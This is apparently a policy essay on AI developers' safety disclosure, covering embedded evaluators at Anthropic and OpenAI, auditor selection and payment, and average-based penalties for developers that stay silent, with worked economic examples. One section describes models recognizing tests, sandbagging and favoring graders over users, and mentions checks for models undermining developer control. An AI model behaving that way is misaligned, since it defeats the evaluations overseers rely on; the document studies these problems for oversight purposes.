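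Anthropic compared the arrangement to stationing examiners permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for a regulator and have legal powers, while METR's researchers are there by agreement with the company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behavior for six weeks. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, because it will analyze what happens inside models during training mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

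The terms at OpenAI are narrower than those at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months with limited access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. These terms appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

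Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to confirm unfavorable facts, because readers would otherwise know that it had chosen not to confirm a specific piece of information. The incentive will be weak if Apollo can't say enough for readers to tell a serious matter from a trivial one.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they speak to. It also notes that OpenAI admits METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale,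 complains that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agrees that the program falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

Access is also of limited use if investigators have too little time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

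It is too early to judge what embedding adds. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without being embedded. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027.

### A confidential check with a public verdict

Most of these arrangements let an outsider read confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. As with the confidential evaluator described earlier, this lowers the developer's proprietary cost because rivals and attackers never see the evidence. How much detail readers lose depends on the form of the conclusion.

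Suppose developers' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. A reviewer reads every file but announces only whether the score is above 40. Publishing the whole file would cost a developer $26 in business lost to rivals, so a developer scoring 92 would be left with $66 if it published. It would also get $66 without publishing, because the average score between 40 and 92 is 66. Only developers above 92 therefore publish, and customers pay $66 for every other approved model, whether it scores 41 or 91. If the reviewer announced the exact scores, customers could tell those models apart without seeing the files.

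A single score would still not be enough for every reader. A hospital and a bank may worry about different failures, and a reader who accepts less risk than the reviewer can't apply a stricter standard to evidence that remains secret.

METR's reviews reduce some of these losses. In October 2025 METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. It found that the public version marked the redactions accurately and that the company's stated reasons for them were, on balance, justified. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public evidence about AI agents used inside the companies. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. The report states that, except where noted, the companies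 redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore rule out important redactions that were not disclosed, without seeing the redacted text.

A reviewer's verdicts are more informative if some of them are negative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of using AI to automate research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR explained its reasons, so readers could judge the criticism themselves.

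### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose four auditors, judging independently, each have a 30 percent chance of approving a borderline model. A developer that approaches all four has a 76 percent chance of getting at least one favorable opinion, and could publish only that one. Repeating a test and reporting only the best score creates the same bias. Requiring the developer to name every auditor it had approached would expose this practice, and Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to prevent it.

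Payment is the more familiar conflict of interest. An auditor that depends on a client's fees risks losing them if it criticizes the client. METR's *Featured Research* page says that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably doesn't need developers' fees. But much of its work depends on access, which a developer can withdraw. Anthropic gave METR its widest access five months after METR's critical review, which suggests that criticism doesn't have to end the relationship. One case can't show how a developer would respond to a finding that threatened an important release.

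A company may also want to buy its assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An assessor that hopes for a similar offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it charges nothing for the assessment.

For level 2 audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. From level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. Stein and colleagues suggest funding auditors with both public money and industry fees, and choosing them for each audit from a pool, based on expertise. Industry fees are less of a problem if a public body collects them and chooses the auditor, because the developer then can't reward a favorable opinion.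 The pool would have to be large enough to offer a choice, but few organizations currently have the skills for the deepest audits.

### Models that recognize a test

Even an independent auditor with full access may get misleading results if a model behaves differently during tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is probably being tested. A model with this ability might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust gases during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

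Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. The collaboration also found that models could increasingly favor what a grader preferred over what users had asked for as reinforcement learning continued. Such a model may do well on a safety test because it has learned what graders reward.

An honestly reported pass is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognize the test and behave well during it. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five is dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and never fails a harmless one. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20 percent to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.8), or about 5 percent. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognize the test and behave well. The test then catches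 only 40 percent of dangerous models, and the chance of danger after a pass is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.8), or about 13 percent. The developer would truthfully report the same result in both cases.

Skeptical readers can't solve this problem by treating silence as bad news, because the developer may not know that its model recognized the test.

Auditors can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware that it's being tested. At level 2, they would use access to the model's internals to investigate sandbagging. Apollo Research plans to examine how models behave both in tests and when OpenAI's staff use them for real work, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Records of real work are useful because a model has less reason to treat real work as a test. But they cover only situations that have already come up, so a model that would misbehave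 only in a rare emergency could have a clean record for years.

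## Penalties set by the average of those who stay silent

Audits and reporting standards let a developer prove what its tests found, but a developer with poor results still has no reason to do so. A regulator could give it one by charging developers that stay silent. The regulator can't match each charge to the harm a developer's models do, because silent developers don't disclose that harm. But it may know the average harm for the whole group, which is all it needs to start charging a penalty based on that average.

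Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, developed this policy for pollution. They first circulated the paper in 2019, published it as a working paper in 2022 and revised it in April 2026. Adverse selection is the process that drove good cars out of Akerlof's used-car market. Under this policy, the government triggers it deliberately by giving the cleanest companies a reason to leave the group that pays the average rate.

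### The choice each company faces

Suppose a government knows how much an industry pollutes in total and how much each company produces, but not how much each company pollutes. Let *e* be a company's emissions per unit of output, and *τ* the tax on each unit of emissions. A company that certifies its emissions rate pays *τe* per unit of output. A silent company pays *τ* times the average emissions rate of all the silent companies per unit of output.

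Certification costs *F*, and the government may add a fee *f*. If *π* is the profit a company makes at a given price after tax, the disclosure threshold *ê* is the emission rate at which certifying and staying silent are equally profitable:

*π*(*p* − *τê*) − (*F* + *f*) = *π*(*p* − *t*), where *t* = *τ*E[*e* | *e* > *ê*].

Companies cleaner than *ê* certify and dirtier ones stay silent. Suppose that every company makes one unit, that rates run evenly from 0 to 100, and that the tax is $1 with no fee. The condition becomes *ê* + *F* = (*ê* + 100)/2, so a certification cost *F* of $10 gives a threshold *ê* of 80. Four-fifths of companies disclose, the same share as when developers faced skeptical customers and a $10 certification cost. But the tax works even if customers don't care how much a company pollutes, so it can also cover harm to other people.

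### What the policy gains

Cicala and colleagues compare certification with a tax that charges every company the overall average rate. The gain to society is approximately

(*v* − *τ*/2) *τ s*′ Var(*ε*) − *F*Ψ(*ê*).

Here *v* is the harm from one unit of emissions, *s*′ is how strongly output responds to price, and Ψ(*ê*) is the share of companies that certify. *ε* is the rate on which a company pays tax, which is its own rate if it certifies and the silent pool's average if it doesn't. When everyone pays the average, *ε* is the same for all companies, so its variance is zero. As companies certify, these rates spread out, so clean companies expand and dirty ones shrink. If the tax equals the harm, the first term is ½*v*²*s*′Var(*ε*). The approximation works best when the tax is small compared with the price of the product.

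Certified companies also save money by polluting less. A silent company saves almost nothing this way, because in a large group its own improvement hardly changes the average. Cicala and colleagues therefore add a second gain, which grows with the share of companies that certify and is larger where pollution is cheap to reduce.

### Starting from a single number

The government can set the charge without knowing how widely emission rates vary. It first charges every company as if it emitted at the average rate, and the cleanest companies certify their actual rates. It then subtracts their emissions from the known total, works out the average for the remaining companies, and raises the charge to match. This leads more companies to certify, and the government repeats the calculation until no more companies certify.

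Cicala and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the only stable outcome if prices stay fixed and the gap E[*e* | *e* > *x*] − *x* shrinks as *x* rises. This gap, between a company's emission rate and the average rate of all dirtier companies, is roughly what the company would save by certifying.

The log-normal distribution, a common model for quantities with a few very large values, does not meet this condition, although the 2023 version says that both it and the normal distribution do. In the standard log-normal, the gap grows from about 1.8 at the median to about 2.5 at the 84th percentile. When a few companies cause most of the harm, the procedure may therefore stop early even though an outcome with much more disclosure would also be stable.

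### Five developers

Suppose five AI developers of equal size have models expected to cause $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $100 million of harm a year. The regulator knows only that the total is $200 million, so it first charges each silent developer the average, $40 million. Certification costs $15 million.

The two best developers certify because their total bills would then be $25 million and $35 million. The average for the other three is $56.7 million, so two of them also certify and pay $45 million and $55 million. The worst developer is the only one that stays silent. It pays $100 million, because certifying would bring its bill to $115 million. The regulator can still work out its harm by subtracting the other four harms from the total.

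With a certification cost of $28 million, the chain stops after one developer. The best developer certifies and pays $38 million instead of $40 million. The average for the other four rises to $47.5 million, but the next developer would pay $48 million if it certified, so it stays silent. Yet if the four best developers had all certified, none of them would want to return to silence. The developer at $40 million would pay $70 million if it joined the worst one in silence, but $68 million if it stayed certified. The table shows what each developer pays in the two stable outcomes, including the certification cost.

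| Expected harm | Only the best developer certifies | All but the worst certify |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $38 million | $38 million |
| $20 million | $47.5 million | $48 million |
| $30 million | $47.5 million | $58 million |
| $40 million | $47.5 million | $68 million |
| $100 million | $47.5 million | $100 million |

The convergence condition fails here because the worst developer is so much worse than the rest. Because it is in the pool, the developer at $40 million gains more by leaving than the developers at $20 million and $30 million, which would have to leave first.

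The developers won't move to the second outcome by themselves, because it makes none of them better off and four of them worse off. The regulator could move them there with small subsidies. Just over $0.5 million would persuade the developer at $20 million to certify, and just over $1.3 million would then persuade the developer at $30 million. The next would certify without help, and the regulator could stop paying. The chain would also continue to the end if certification cost less than about $26.7 million.

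If we ignore any effort to make models safer, certification achieves a share of the possible gain equal to Var(*ε*)/Var(*e*). If certification stops after the best developer, that share is only 225/1,000, or 22.5 percent. If four developers are certified, it is 100 percent, because every developer then pays for its own harm.

### Why companies certify too much

In the example with the higher cost, the best developer spends $28 million on certification to cut its charge by $30 million. The charges on the other four rise by $7.5 million each, a total of $30 million, which offsets the best developer's reduction. If nothing else changes, the models do as much harm as before and society has lost the $28 million spent on certification.

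Cicala and colleagues would correct this with a fee on certification, equal to the tax that the company at the threshold saves:

*f* = *v*(E[*e* | *e* > *ê*] − *ê*) *s*(*p* − *t*).

The last factor is the company's output. With this fee, a company no longer certifies just to shift its tax bill onto others, but only if the improvement in what it and others produce is worth the cost. If certification were free, it would waste nothing, so there would be no reason for a fee.

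The case for a certification fee is weaker in AI. In the pollution model, a certificate is useful only for setting the right tax, but a developer's test results could also help customers avoid a dangerous use or help other developers find the same weakness. If those benefits were large enough, the regulator should subsidize certification instead.

### Methane from oil wells

Cicala and colleagues apply the policy to methane from wells drilled in 2019 in the Permian Basin, an oil field in Texas and New Mexico. In the sample they use, 15 percent of sites produced 70 percent of the emissions. They value the harm at $1,500 a ton. The table compares a tax on output at the average rate with a tax on each well's own emissions. They expect voluntary certification to lead to the second.

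| | Tax at the average rate | Tax on each well's emissions, approximate | Tax on each well's emissions, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane avoided, out of 2.11 million tons | 0.08 million | 1.70 million | 1.14 million |
| Net gain to society | $0.06 billion | $1.27 billion | $1.20 billion |

The approximate method gives a cut of about 80 percent, a figure that Cicala and colleagues also feature in slides from June 2023. The exact calculation gives only 54 percent. The approximation is inaccurate for the leakiest wells, where the tax would exceed the value of the oil and gas. The most a company can do is leave such a well undrilled, but in the formula the well's output can fall below zero. The exact calculation's weakness is that it requires assumptions about how drilling costs vary and how much it costs to stop leaks. The estimated gain is similar under both methods, though its 95 percent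 range under the exact method runs from $0.61 billion to $2.46 billion.

In the simulated first round, about 65 percent of sites certify, but society gains almost nothing. The wells at these sites leak little, so their owners have little to fix, and owners of uncertified wells still pay a charge based on the original average. When the government raises the charge, another 20 percent of sites certify and the gain grows by about $300 million. The gain keeps growing as owners of dirtier wells certify them. Cicala and colleagues conclude that if certifying every well isn't worth the cost, certifying some of them isn't either. They estimate the gain at about $425,000 per site and the cost of certification at no more than about $100,000, even with monthly inspections for eight years. An AI regulator should also expect little gain from the first certificates, because they would come from the most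 careful developers.

Cicala and colleagues also argue that the policy would meet less opposition than a compulsory tax on emissions. Clean companies save money by certifying, so they have a reason to support it, and each increase in the charge falls on a smaller group. A bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2021 included a voluntary scheme drawn from their work. The final law instead contained a compulsory fee calculated mostly from standard leak rates for each type of equipment, so it did not test the average-based design. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, the Trump administration has since repealed the fee and postponed rules that would have made companies look for leaks.

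The policy also depends on accurate certificates. Rossi, Cunningham and Westervelt (2026), in *Probe Reveals Faults Of Certification For US Gas Sites' Methane Emissions*, question whether private certifiers can credibly show that gas exporters meet new European methane rules. MiQ, which runs the largest voluntary program and covers about a fifth of US gas production, maintains that its framework fits those rules.

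A false certificate does more damage under an average-based penalty than under an ordinary tax, because the regulator attributes the missing harm to the developers that are still silent. Suppose the AI developer that causes $40 million of harm obtained a certificate for $20 million, and three others were certified correctly. The regulator would subtract the certified $80 million from the $200 million total and charge the last developer $120 million. If certification cost $15 million, that developer would do better to certify its true harm of $100 million. The five certificates would then add up to only $180 million, so the regulator would know that there was an error but not which certificate was false.

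### Brazilian steel and markets without a charge

A government can't tax foreign factories, but it can tax the goods it imports from them. Cicala and colleagues simulate this for Brazilian steel sold to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the simulation, Brazil has no carbon tax, and the OECD countries already tax their own steelmakers' emissions. The table shows the further gains from four policies.

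| Policy | Gain to the world | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff at the Brazilian average | $714 million | 5.6 million tons |
| Certification without a fee | $692 million | 6.3 million tons |
| Certification with the best fee | $866 million | 11.1 million tons |
| Carbon tax in Brazil as well | $1,212 million | 24.4 million tons |

Without a fee, certification produces a slightly smaller gain than the plain tariff. (The paper's percentages and breakdown of the result imply a gain closer to $708 million than $692 million, still less than the tariff's.) This is because Brazilian steelmakers can also sell at home, where nobody taxes their emissions. When certification is cheap, the clean mills switch to exporting. That leaves less of their steel for Brazilian buyers, so the price in Brazil rises and the dirtiest mills expand to fill the gap.

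Cicala and colleagues call this backfilling and estimate that it costs $228 million without a fee, more than the $150 million gained by moving production to cleaner mills. The best fee makes exporting less attractive to the clean mills, so the Brazilian price rises less and the loss from backfilling falls to $10 million.

The steel result may be less secure than the methane one. In the abstract of the April 2026 revision, Cicala and colleagues still report significant gains for methane, but they treat international policy as an extension and no longer mention steel. The estimates for both industries come from the 2023 version.

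In comments on the paper, Henriet (2023) points to signs of diversion in existing programs. When California put a price on emissions from imported electricity, neighboring states could send it their carbon-free power and keep the rest. Under the European carbon market, companies increased emissions at plants that the rules didn't cover. Henriet also asks whether a fee on certification would comply with world trade rules, and whether the results depend on assuming that clean and dirty producers have the same costs. She notes that if only clean producers could expand, such a charge could, in an extreme case, raise emissions above their level without any tax.

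An AI developer could divert its models at least as easily, since a model, unlike steel, needs no shipping. It could certify the version it sells in a country with a penalty and offer a riskier version elsewhere, or keep the riskier version for its own staff. A criminal who used the riskier version abroad could still attack people in the country that imposed the penalty. A charge on all of a developer's activity worldwide would close this gap, but only if the regulator could make a foreign developer pay.

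### Default values in the European carbon levy

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a levy on the emissions from producing imported goods, has a similar design. Importers can pay based on a producer's actual emissions or on a default value. According to Henriet, the 2022 proposal set the default at the EU average. Later draft rules, quoted by Cicala and colleagues, used the average for each product and exporting country plus a mark-up, and allowed updates as better information arrived.

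A default of this kind covers all producers in a country, including those that have certified, so it doesn't automatically rise when the clean ones certify. The mark-up partly makes up for this. Suppose certification costs each of the five AI developers $15 million, and the regulator charges every silent developer a fixed $52 million, which is the overall average plus 30 percent. The three best developers certify. The developer that does $40 million of harm stays silent, because certifying would bring its total to $55 million. The worst developer also stays silent and pays for only about half of the harm it does.

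A mark-up works better on an average that the regulator keeps updating. With the $28 million certification cost, which stopped the chain after one developer, a mark-up of only 3 percent would keep it going. After the best developer certified, the charge for staying silent would rise to $48.9 million, just above the $48 million that the next developer would pay if it certified. The charge would then rise to $58.4 million, enough to make the developer with $30 million of harm certify, and then to $72.1 million, enough for the developer with $40 million. The worst developer would stay silent and pay $103 million, slightly more than its harm.

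That small excess is one disadvantage of a mark-up, and it could be much more serious for a developer that has done little harm but can't prove it, perhaps because no accepted test exists for its kind of model. The average-based penalty already overcharges such a developer, and by more each time a better developer leaves the pool.

### Norm rates for a tax on tokens

The closest proposal in AI is meant to raise revenue, not to make developers disclose safety tests. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell, partly to replace the income tax that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. A company could under-report its tokens because only it sees everything its model processes.

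Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies first try to verify the token count from outside. If that failed, the tax authority would apply a norm rate, the average number of tokens for that type of model. An audit with access to the inside of the model would be the last resort. They compare the norm rate to one that Norway uses to stop companies from avoiding tax, but say that how to set the norm rate for tokens is an unsolved problem. Somebody would have to collect data on each type of model, allow for different languages and decide how often to update the averages.

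The norm rate is based on all use of a type of model, whereas an average-based penalty is based only on the use that auditors couldn't verify. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per request. A company that uses 600 would want to help the auditors, but one that uses 1,500 pays less tax if the audit fails. If the authority calculated the norm only from companies with unverified counts, it would rise as light users had their counts verified, and heavy users would gradually lose their advantage. A full audit would also catch the heavy users, but Irwin and colleagues want to keep it in reserve because companies would object to revealing their intellectual property.

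A safety penalty could still measure output in tokens, the counterpart of barrels of oil. A developer would pay for its expected harm per million tokens, multiplied by how many million tokens it sold. Irwin and colleagues explain why computing operations would be a less stable measure of output. If a company found a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations would halve.

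### What the charge would need in AI

Neither Cicala and colleagues nor Irwin and colleagues apply an average-based penalty to AI developers' safety reports. Cicala and colleagues suggest other uses, including taxes on miles driven, tax audits and criminal investigations. The case for using the penalty in AI therefore depends on how well its assumptions fit AI developers' reporting, and several fit badly.

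The regulator has to know the total harm. For methane, researchers can estimate it from the air. The Salata Institute (2026), a climate institute at Harvard, describes a study that used satellites to measure emissions from oil and gas operations in the Permian. Nobody can observe the expected harm from AI models this way, because the part that worries people most is a disaster that hasn't happened.

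The effect of a mistake in the total depends on its direction. In the five-developer example with a certification cost of $15 million, suppose the regulator thinks the total is $140 million when it is $200 million. The first charge is $28 million, so the best developer certifies. The charge for the remaining four then rises to $32.5 million. The developer at $20 million would pay $35 million if it certified, so it stays silent, and no more developers certify. None of the silent developers has a reason to tell the regulator that its estimate is too low.

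If the regulator instead guesses $260 million, all five developers certify, because the charge on the worst one would otherwise reach $160 million. Their certified harms add up to $200 million, which the regulator can see doesn't match its estimate. It might still suspect that the certificates were too low, since it has no satellite to check the total. But a high guess at least leads developers to disclose their evidence, provided they can produce it.

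The regulator also needs a common unit of harm. It can multiply tons of methane by $1,500, but it has no agreed way to add a chance of helping a terrorist to a number of successful frauds. The worst harms are especially hard to express as a rate. A one-in-10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected harm of $100 million, the same as the worst developer in the example. A one-in-100,000 chance is $10 million, the same as the best. No existing safety test could reliably tell those two developers apart, so a certificate based on that difference would be mostly guesswork.

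Such extreme harms also limit what a penalty can achieve, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose each of the five could pay at most $50 million and certification costs $15 million. The three best developers would still certify. The developer at $40 million would not, because certifying would cost it $55 million and staying silent would cost at most $50 million.

Having only a few companies creates different problems. Cicala and colleagues assume so many companies that no single one can affect the average. Among five developers, the best one adds $7.5 million to each rival's bill when it certifies, so it might certify even at a small direct loss to weaken its competitors. Paying rivals to stay silent is also easier. With certification costing $15 million, the worst developer pays $100 million if the others certify in turn, but only $40 million if everyone stays silent. It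 could pay the best developer slightly more than $15 million and the next best slightly more than $5 million not to certify. The other two would then have no reason to certify, and the worst developer would save nearly $40 million. Such a deal would be impractical among the owners of 3,000 wells, and competition law could forbid it among developers.

Training compute fits the assumptions better than harm does. It can be measured in a standard unit, and a regulator could estimate the total from chip sales. Developers that accounted for their chip time would pay for what they had used, and the others would pay based on the average for the remaining chips. But a charge like this might lead developers to disclose records of training runs without disclosing any safety tests.

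A regulator that couldn't put a price on harm could use inspections instead of a tax. Cicala and colleagues suggest that inspectors with limited time concentrate on companies that haven't certified, so that each company that certifies exposes the rest to closer scrutiny. An AI regulator could do this without knowing the total harm or its price, but the pressure on developers would depend on how likely an inspection was to find a problem and on the consequences if it did.

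## Fines, audits and the decision to take part

A regulator has to know the industry's total harm to set an average-based penalty, and nobody knows that total for AI. The regulator could instead charge every developer that doesn't disclose the same fixed fine, or presume that each one is as bad as the worst developer could be.

### Fixed fines and worst-case presumptions

The five developers in the earlier example have models that cause expected harms of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $100 million a year. A developer that certifies its harm pays for that harm and for certification. If certification costs $15 million, a fixed fine of $50 million works like the fixed $52 million charge described earlier, so the three developers with the lowest expected harms certify and the other two pay the fine. The table compares this fine with an average-based penalty and a worst-case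 presumption.

| Charge for staying silent | Developers that certify at a cost of $15 million | Developers that certify at a cost of $28 million | What the worst developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm of the silent pool | 4 | 1 | $100 million, or $47.5 million at the higher cost |
| Fixed fine of $50 million | 3 | 2 | $50 million |
| Worst-case presumption of $100 million | 4 | 4 | $100 million |

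A fixed fine doesn't rise as better developers certify, so it can't set off a chain of certifications, and the regulator has to choose the right amount at the start. If certification costs $15 million, no developer would certify under a $20 million fine, but all five would under a fine above $115 million.

These figures assume that certified developers also pay for their harm. If the regulator fined developers for not disclosing but charged nothing for a bad result, certification would cost a developer only $15 million, and any fine above that would lead all five to certify. A regulator that mainly wants information can therefore set a smaller fine if it doesn't also charge for bad results. It would then have to rely on customers or the courts to make developers reduce the harm, and if customers punished bad results, the fine would have to be larger.

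The worst-case presumption is the strongest of the three rules, and to apply it the regulator needs to know only how bad the worst developer could be. Its disadvantage is that it treats developers that have nothing to hide but can't prove it just as harshly as those that are hiding something.

### Leaving the market

Suppose no accepted test exists for the model that causes $20 million of harm. Under the worst-case presumption, its developer pays $100 million a year. Under the average-based penalty, with certification at $15 million, the developers at $10 million and $30 million certify, and the other three pay about $53 million each. The developer at $40 million now stays silent too, because certifying would cost it $55 million. If the developer of the untestable model earns $60 million a year from it, that developer stays in the market under the average-based penalty but leaves under the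 worst-case presumption, even though those earnings are three times the harm the model causes.

A developer withdraws a model when even its cheapest option costs more than the model earns. Withdrawal is sometimes the right outcome. If the worst developer's model earned $90 million a year while doing $100 million of harm, the developer would withdraw it under the worst-case presumption. Under the $50 million fine, the developer would keep offering the model and make $40 million.

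A regulator that judges its success by counting failures may mistake the costly withdrawal of an AI system for an improvement. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers an AI system that has become less reliable and a fallback that could replace it. Suppose each failure costs $1,000, the system fails in 5 percent of tasks, and human staff fail in 2 percent. Switching to staff avoids $30 of harm per task. If staff cost $50 more per task than the system, the switch loses $20 per task. A count of failures would miss this loss and show only the fall from 5 percent to 2 percent.

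### What outsiders infer from a refusal

Many schemes for AI developers are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to join. Economists usually assume that a refusal reveals nothing about whoever refuses. Cramton and Palfrey drop that assumption in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (1990; journal version 1995) and show that a refusal can suggest either strength or weakness.

In the paper's main example, two companies with private production costs between 0 and 1 consider forming a cartel. The company with lower costs would do all the production, and they would share the revenue. If a company's rival could infer nothing from a refusal, both companies would join whatever their costs, since even the company that gains least would earn about 0.100 in the cartel and 0.093 outside it. But low-cost companies gain the least from joining, so a company that refuses looks like a low-cost one. Its rival expects it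 to produce a lot and cuts its own output, which makes refusing more profitable. Companies with costs below about 0.44 would rather refuse, and the cartel fails.

Cramton and Palfrey then replace the cartel with a rule that anyone who produces must produce at least a small minimum quantity. Only companies with high costs dislike this rule, because they would otherwise have produced less than the minimum. A refusal now suggests high costs, and a rival that expects a weak competitor has reason to produce more. Refusing is no longer worthwhile, so every company accepts the rule, including some that would have rejected it if a refusal had revealed nothing.

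In both cases, Cramton and Palfrey require the inference to be consistent. The types that outsiders believe would refuse must be exactly those that gain by refusing, given that belief.

The same reasoning applies to a scheme in which AI developers share safety reports. The most careful developers may have little to learn from the others. If they gain least by joining, customers may see a refusal as a sign of confidence, and the careful developers stay out. If the scheme mainly burdens developers with something to hide, a refusal looks bad, and even those developers may join. When Anthropic didn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, outsiders had no firm basis for choosing between these readings, because they didn't know which developers lose most from such tests.

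### What different developers are able to prove

A regulator that designs its own scheme can decide what to ask for, but it can treat one developer better than another only if the other can't submit the same evidence or wouldn't want to. In 1986 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont gave a condition under which a regulator can achieve as much with a rule that makes everyone report truthfully as with any other rule. The condition is that if type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C.

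Suppose the condition fails because a developer can exaggerate its safety score by up to 10 points without detection. The regulator wants to approve developers that score 60 and reject those that score 50. If it approves claims of 60, developers at 50 will claim 60 and be approved. If it approves only claims of 70, developers at 60 can exaggerate enough to pass, but those at 50 can't. The regulator then makes the right decisions, but only because its rule would reject a developer at 60 that reported its true score.

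In two papers on documentary evidence, from 2004 and 2007, Jesse Bull and Joel Watson identified a case in which the regulator can simply ask for everything. Each developer must have one complete file that proves whatever any smaller selection from it would prove. Developers' evidence may not meet this condition. For instance, an evaluator might have time for only two of three demonstrations, so no developer could present all its evidence. The regulator may then do better to hear the developer's claim first and decide afterwards which demonstrations to ask for.

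### Promising to treat silence harshly

When a developer withholds information from its report, readers normally estimate the developer's type as accurately as they can. A regulator could instead promise in advance to assume a worse type. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015; final version published in 2017) finds that such a promise has no benefit under certain conditions.

In one example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with good evidence show it. The rest say nothing, and the dean pays them their average value, 50.

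If the dean promised to pay only 30 for silence, professors with bad evidence would no longer gain by hiding it, but the dean's average loss would rise. Hart and colleagues measure this loss by the square of the error in each salary. Paying 50 for silence gives an average loss of 150. Paying 30 underpays every professor without evidence by 30 and raises the average loss to 450, the same as if the dean ignored all evidence and paid everyone 60.

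The result holds only if everyone asked for evidence wants the highest possible reward, anyone can pass for a type with less evidence, and people tell the whole truth when they lose nothing by it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome using a different method of choosing between equilibria. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman proved a related result in 2019, and *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) places both in a line of research that began with Glazer and Rubinstein in 2004.

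In the United States, the right to remain silent means that courts may not hold a defendant's silence against him. Hart and colleagues argue that the law should allow inferences from silence, because the best rule in their model relies on the same inferences an ordinary skeptical reader would make. Their argument supports letting an AI regulator count silence against a developer, but only as much as the evidence justifies, which is less than it would count under a worst-case presumption.

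A regulator's promise can be valuable when developers want different things. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives an abstract example that fits a regulator choosing whether to block a model, restrict it or release it fully. Suppose 40 percent of models are safe. Developers of dangerous models can prove the danger, but developers of safe ones can't prove safety. The developer of a dangerous model values full release at 1, restricted release at 0.75 and a block at 0. The regulator promises restricted release to any developer that proves its model is dangerous, while silent developers face a 25 percent chance of a block and a 75 percent chance of full release. The developer of a dangerous model can expect 0.75 either way, so it is willing to prove the danger.

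With the payoffs in Hancart's example, the regulator gets 1.55 on average with a promise, compared with 1.45 from restricting everything, its best option without one. But it has to block a quarter of the silent developers even though it knows they all have safe models. If developers expected it to relent, those with dangerous models would stay silent too.

A promise can also help when the penalty is meant to change how developers behave before they report. Suppose $25 million of safety work would cut a model's expected harm from $60 million to $20 million. A developer that does the work has a 50% chance of being able to prove it, and one that doesn't can prove nothing. A regulator that matches each charge to the harm it expects will charge silent developers at most $60 million. The work then saves the developer at most $40 million half of the time, or $20 million on average. That is less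 than the work costs, so the developer doesn't do it.

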